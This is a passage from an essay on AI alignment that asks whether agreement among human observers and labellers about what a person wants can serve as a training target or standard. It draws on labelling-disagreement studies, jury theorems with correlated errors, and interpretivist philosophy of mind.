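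Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each labeller 5% to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues instead estimate how reliable the labellers are, infer a single true label for each pair, and give more weight in training to pairs on which people agree. This is sensible if the disagreement comes from careless work, but such a method may mistake a labeller with unusual but consistent tastes for an unreliable one.

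### Different meanings of "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Repeating a question to the same labeller may not reveal this difference, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

In the earlier example, a student asks a chatbot how to tell their parents about dropping out of university. The first labeller chooses the answer with the most information about other courses, the second chooses the one that acknowledges the student's fear, and the third chooses the one with a script for the phone call. Yet they may agree completely about what the student feels and needs, and they might all choose the same answer if asked which was the most comforting.

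Better instructions are more likely to fix this cause of disagreement than any of the others. Developers could define "helpful", or ask separate questions about information, comfort and practical use. Adding more labellers would only reproduce the mixture of meanings. Developers have to ask labellers what they meant to discover that the mixture exists. In the preference dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, labellers wrote explanations for 44% of the labels.

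### Ratings and comparisons

Many researchers think that people judge two answers more reliably by comparing them than by rating each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people do both. Their 33 labellers, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic, with two people judging each pair. On separate occasions, they rated each answer from 1 to 5 and chose the better answer or said that neither was better.

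Comparisons produced about the same level of agreement as ratings. When the researchers inferred each person's preference from their ratings, two people gave the same verdict 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38. When people compared the answers directly, the figures were 59% and 0.40.

When the same person scored two AI answers separately and also chose between them, the scores and the choice matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people's choices matched. Ties account for much of the mismatch, because someone who gives both answers a 4 may still pick one when asked to choose. The scores favoured one answer and the choice favoured the other in only 12% of cases.

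People mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the overlap between the two sets of strongly disputed pairs at 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the answers. However, random error could produce a similar result. If labellers sometimes choose carelessly, they will disagree about different pairs each time, even when the format stays the same. The researchers would have had to repeat one of the formats to tell these explanations apart.

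Changing the format therefore did not raise agreement, and neither did adding more labels. Krippendorff's alpha for the strength of preference was 0.45 when the researchers pooled the labels from both formats and 0.44 for comparisons alone. Removing the most disputed pairs raised kappa to about 0.7, but this rise was almost guaranteed because they chose those pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Better instructions might have raised agreement more. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their labellers could judge by different standards.

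### Disagreement among experts

Even experienced judges may apply different standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored the proposals, without seeing any of the experts' scores. Its scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. These rates should have been similar if all nine experts had scored the same proposals by the same standard, although some of the gap may be due to differences between the proposals.

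The experts also changed their minds, though never by more than one point. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds.

Lin and colleagues then adjusted the model to imitate each expert, using a few examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of how they scored proposals made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The researchers suggest that experts can't fully put their standards into words. The experts also wrote these accounts after the original scoring, so they may have described standards they hadn't used. Or the model, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, may have used the accounts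 poorly.

Shared written criteria would probably help experts agree on qualities they can check in the text, such as how specific a proposal is. They would help less with originality or competitive advantage, because those judgments depend on what each expert knows about the market. Averaging ratings from more experts would reduce the effect of an expert changing a rating by one point, but the average would still combine ratings based on different standards.

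## What agreement would have to show to serve as a standard

Omar pays for a gym membership every month but has not gone since January. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people who hear this say that he wants to exercise but keeps putting it off, and the other ten say that he has lost interest. An engineer building an assistant for Omar could conclude that people share assumptions about what an unused membership means, or that the assistant should learn to give the majority's answer. The boldest conclusion would be that the majority's answer is correct simply because good observers would interpret Omar that way.

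These conclusions need different evidence. People can share a false assumption, and a majority can be a useful guide for training even if it is sometimes wrong. But if good interpretation is what makes an answer correct, we have to say who counts as a good interpreter.

### Agreement as evidence of shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone fits any set of wants. From this they conclude only that people who often agree about each other's irrationality "must share normative assumptions".

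Explanations that nobody proposes provide the best support for this step. For example, Omar might have joined a gym because he hates exercise and always does the opposite of what he wants. This fits his behaviour, but no ordinary observer would suggest it, and researchers do not offer it as an option. Published agreement figures therefore cover only disputes between sensible explanations. If researchers included every explanation that fits the behaviour, people would agree almost perfectly that most of them are absurd.

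Armstrong also describes a more specific shared assumption in his blog post *Normative assumptions: regret*. He points out that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias. Anchoring is the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. In principle, people might enjoy paying prices close to numbers they have just heard, but almost nobody argues this.

A second post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), compares anchoring with two similar cases. In one, buyers pay more when the seller compliments them than when the seller insults them. In the other, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the response to the random number a bias and the response to the broadcast compliment perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. The buyers behave the same way in all three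 cases, so his judgements differ because of what he thinks people care about. He expects others to judge the cases similarly but does not cite a survey.

The weakness in the argument is that observers can reach the same conclusion from different assumptions. In the earlier example, a student turns left towards either the café or the library. An observer who thinks the student usually takes the quicker path (β = 1) and both goals are equally likely is 77% sure of the café. Another observer, who thinks the student hardly cares about distance (β = 0.1) but goes to the café 74% of the time, should also be 77% sure. If the student turns right instead, the first observer should give the café only a 14% chance, while the second should still give it 71%.

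Researchers therefore have to vary the case before they can infer that observers share assumptions. If observers still agree when the distances, the student's habits and the available goals change, they are less likely to be reaching the same answers from different assumptions.

Armstrong does not think shared assumptions can settle everything, because he expects people's readings of each other to work only in typical situations. He considers the world of Star Trek more typical than seventh-century China, because its characters are slightly exaggerated modern people. He expects our readings to start failing for artificial minds and for people who have radically altered their own minds. He also thinks people's values are inconsistent and incomplete, and that different cultures would fill the gaps very differently.

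The post about regret shows how much a plausible assumption can leave open. Someone says they are happy when given a sword but unhappy when given a phone. If we assume that people express regret truthfully, this person prefers the sword. But they might still be trying to hide that preference and always failing to lie. Armstrong adds that we do not always take such statements at face value, for example when someone is talking to the relative who gave them the present. If Omar says that he really must get back to the gym, observers may agree that regret is usually sincere and still disagree about whether his is.

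### Agreement as a target for training

Engineers often need a single answer for each case, and a majority vote is an easy way to get one. In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities. If each judge chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. With enough judges, the majority will almost never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares this to tossing a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most are correct.

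The argument fails if the judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror may find this evidence convincing, so adding jurors does not help. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

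A shared assumption can have the same effect as shared evidence. The table compares two kinds of panel whose members are each right 60% of the time overall. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, a shared assumption misleads everyone in a fifth of cases, and in the other cases each judge is independently right 75% of the time:

| Number of judges | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if one assumption misleads everyone in a fifth of cases |
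|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

Adding judges cannot raise the second kind of panel's accuracy above 80%. With 3 or 11 judges, it does slightly better than the first kind, so a small trial would not reveal this limit. Two of its members also agree more often, choosing the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for two judges whose errors are independent. An engineer who picked the panel with higher agreement would therefore pick the one with the lower limit on accuracy.

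Even a unanimous vote may be weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In Dietrich and List's model, suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that the evidence is misleading in a fifth of cases. If ten million jurors all vote to convict, there is a 20% chance that the defendant is innocent. If instead only one defendant in ten is guilty, a unanimous guilty verdict is correct 31% of the time.

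The figure of a fifth is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often shared assumptions mislead observers about what people want. But shared influences are hard to avoid altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judges who vote in secret can still make related errors because they share evidence, language, concepts or methods. An engineer who wants to help Omar would do better to ask Omar's sister, who may know that he has hurt his knee, than another hundred strangers.

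### Whether to keep the disagreement

Engineers who train a machine on majority labels discard the minority's answers, even when these contain no errors. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve genuine variation between labellers as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They accept that developers should try to prevent errors, such as misread instructions and wrong clicks, but think that variation due to differences in people's values "cannot and should not be eliminated".

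They propose that developers recruit labellers as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and publish every label instead of only the majority's choice. They also suggest measuring how much worse off a minority is with a general model than with one made for it. When a system has to give a single answer, they recommend following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

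Their argument is strongest when labellers report their own preferences. If one person likes brisk advice and another likes gentle advice, both labels can be correct, and a majority vote misrepresents one of them. The argument is weaker when labellers guess what someone else wants. If 90 people think Omar is putting off exercise and ten think he has lost interest, the disagreement alone does not make the minority view partly correct. The ten votes are still useful because they may show that the case is uncertain and that the assistant should ask Omar before acting.

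Developers therefore need to know which kind of judgement a label records, as well as whether it contains an error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors are hard to distinguish from genuine variation in practice. They cite research on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as evidence that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure errors, but that research had no category for labellers who misread an answer.

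Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would change what people have to agree about. They argue that the people affected should negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills, such as that of an assistant, and that developers should not try to combine everyone's preferences into one target. People who disagree about Omar could still agree that an assistant should not cancel someone's membership without asking. But an assistant that follows this rule would still have to decide whether to raise the subject, and would need some idea of what Omar wants to do so.

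### More data about the person

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that engineers would not solve the problem by collecting far more data about the target instead of relying on observers. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and that we must find any reasonable description of roughly what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, because a real machine would have much less to work with, and he thinks it remains wide open.

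An assistant could use such a table to predict exactly when Omar would stay at home, but not to decide whether to wake him for the gym or help him cancel his membership. That decision depends on which parts of his behaviour are mistakes. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even perfect predictions would only allow the assistant to imitate Omar. Helping him do better than he does now requires a theory of his errors. Christiano suspects that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals is about as hard as describing their behaviour completely.

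He accepts that simple theories of error have been good enough for narrow tasks. A driver behaves fairly rationally, and a machine can treat the occasional wrong turn as random. He doubts that such theories would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's mistakes are less random and their goals less obvious.

The same difficulty arises if the machine learns from observers instead of from Omar. With enough data, it could predict exactly what they would say about him, but it would reproduce any mistakes they share. This may be acceptable if the goal is to match ordinary human judgement. If the goal is to understand Omar better than the observers do, the engineer needs evidence that could show they are wrong even when they agree, such as what Omar says after thinking it over.

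### Agreement as what makes an attribution correct

Some philosophers think there is no fact about what people want beyond what a good interpreter would conclude. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this view in the work of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. As he states it, a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would conclude that they do. The view treats desires in the same way. The interpreter must not start out knowing the person's thoughts, because the definition would then be empty.

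Byrne argues that Davidson and Dennett have different interpreters in mind. Davidson's interpreter is like a scientist in a strange land, who has to work out what people mean and believe from evidence such as the sounds they make when it rains. Dennett's interpreter follows the same practices as ordinary people but never misapplies them, has unlimited concentration and knows every relevant fact that is not about the person's mind.

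Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how this kind of interpretation works. We treat someone as a rational agent and work out what they ought to believe, given what they have been exposed to, and what they ought to want, starting with basic desires for things such as food, comfort and freedom from pain. We then predict that they will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that these are objective but can be discovered only by using this strategy.

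This view has an attractive answer to the puzzle of the woman who passes up the cake. If we have to begin by treating her as rational, we cannot conclude that she craves cake and always acts against her cravings. That conclusion would break the rules of interpretation, and on this view no further fact could make it true. Armstrong's position is similar in one respect. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he writes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of what someone wants, so they are not correct or incorrect in themselves. We can only ask whether they produce a definition that we find acceptable.

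Dennett's account is least helpful about mistakes. He recommends starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances require, but he sets aside the "particularly knotty problems of interpretation" that he says irrationality raises. Omar's case depends on this revision. He probably doesn't want to go to the gym if we treat him as fully rational, but he probably does if we allow that he procrastinates. Both interpretations predict that he will stay at home tomorrow, so we can't use predictive success to choose between them until their predictions differ.

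The most serious objection to using agreement as a standard is that a whole community can be wrong together. If everyone in a village assumes that unmarried women want husbands, they will interpret a woman's every visit to the market as a search for one, even if she does not want to marry. She may also have desires she never reveals. Someone who has wanted for years to leave the village, but has never said so or acted on it, seems to have a desire that even the best observer of her behaviour would miss.

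Interpretivists can answer the first part of this objection, because they do not claim that the majority is always right. An ideal interpreter would notice that the woman goes to the market to sell eggs. Dennett uses astrology as an example of a popular strategy that does not work. The hidden desire is a harder case for them. Byrne allows that an interpreter could take account of facts inside a person's head, but he notes that neither Davidson nor Dennett thinks this is necessary.

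This defence makes the view much less useful to engineers. They can measure how far real observers agree, but the standard is an ideal interpreter's judgement, and nobody knows how close the two are. They also cannot use Condorcet's argument to connect them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, jury theorems need a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If the panel's verdict made an answer correct, it would make no sense to ask how often the panel was right.

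Ideal interpreters might also disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition, going back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, which holds that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people follow many norms when they attribute beliefs, so interpretivists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. If the same is true of wants, two cultures could each interpret Omar perfectly by their own norms and reach different conclusions about what he wants, and there might be no further fact to settle which was right.

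### Tests for a standard

An engineer who wants to use observers' agreement as a standard should first measure pairwise agreement, corrected for chance, on the kinds of cases the machine will face. Ambiguous cases matter most, and observers should describe in their own words what the target wants before they see a list of options. Even high agreement could come from a shared mistake.

To find out whether observers' errors are independent, the engineer needs to count how often two observers are both wrong in cases where the answer is known from other evidence. In the earlier example, each judge is wrong 40% of the time, so both should be wrong in 16% of cases if their errors are independent. With the shared assumption, both are wrong in 25%. This comparison would reveal the problem even in a panel too small for the majority's accuracy to reveal it. Identifying the cause would take experiments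 like the one that showed the same footage at different speeds.

Observers' conclusions should also match what targets say about themselves more often than a simple guess about what most people want would. Where possible, targets should answer privately, have time to reflect and answer again later. Their behaviour provides a further check, but only if it separates the competing explanations. We would learn little about Omar from another missed session. If he eagerly accepted a friend's offer to go with him, that would be better evidence that he had been procrastinating, although this depends on an assumption about how people respond to offers of help.

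The results should hold when observers from different cultures, political groups and professions judge the same targets. If the groups disagree, the targets' own reports may show that one group understands them better. If no group does, the engineer will have to decide whose interpretation the machine should follow, or have it treat the question as unsettled.

The hardest test is whether the standard still works in unfamiliar situations, where Armstrong expects people's readings to fail. Researchers could start with targets whose lives are familiar to the observers, then move to people with rare illnesses, unusual jobs or very different customs. At each step, they would measure how far observers agree and how well they match the targets' own accounts. If the match falls while agreement stays high, observers are sharing assumptions that no longer fit. In situations that nobody has yet experienced,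 there are no targets to ask, so the engineer could only estimate from the earlier steps how quickly observers become unreliable, and have the machine ask the people affected before it acts on a guess about what they want.
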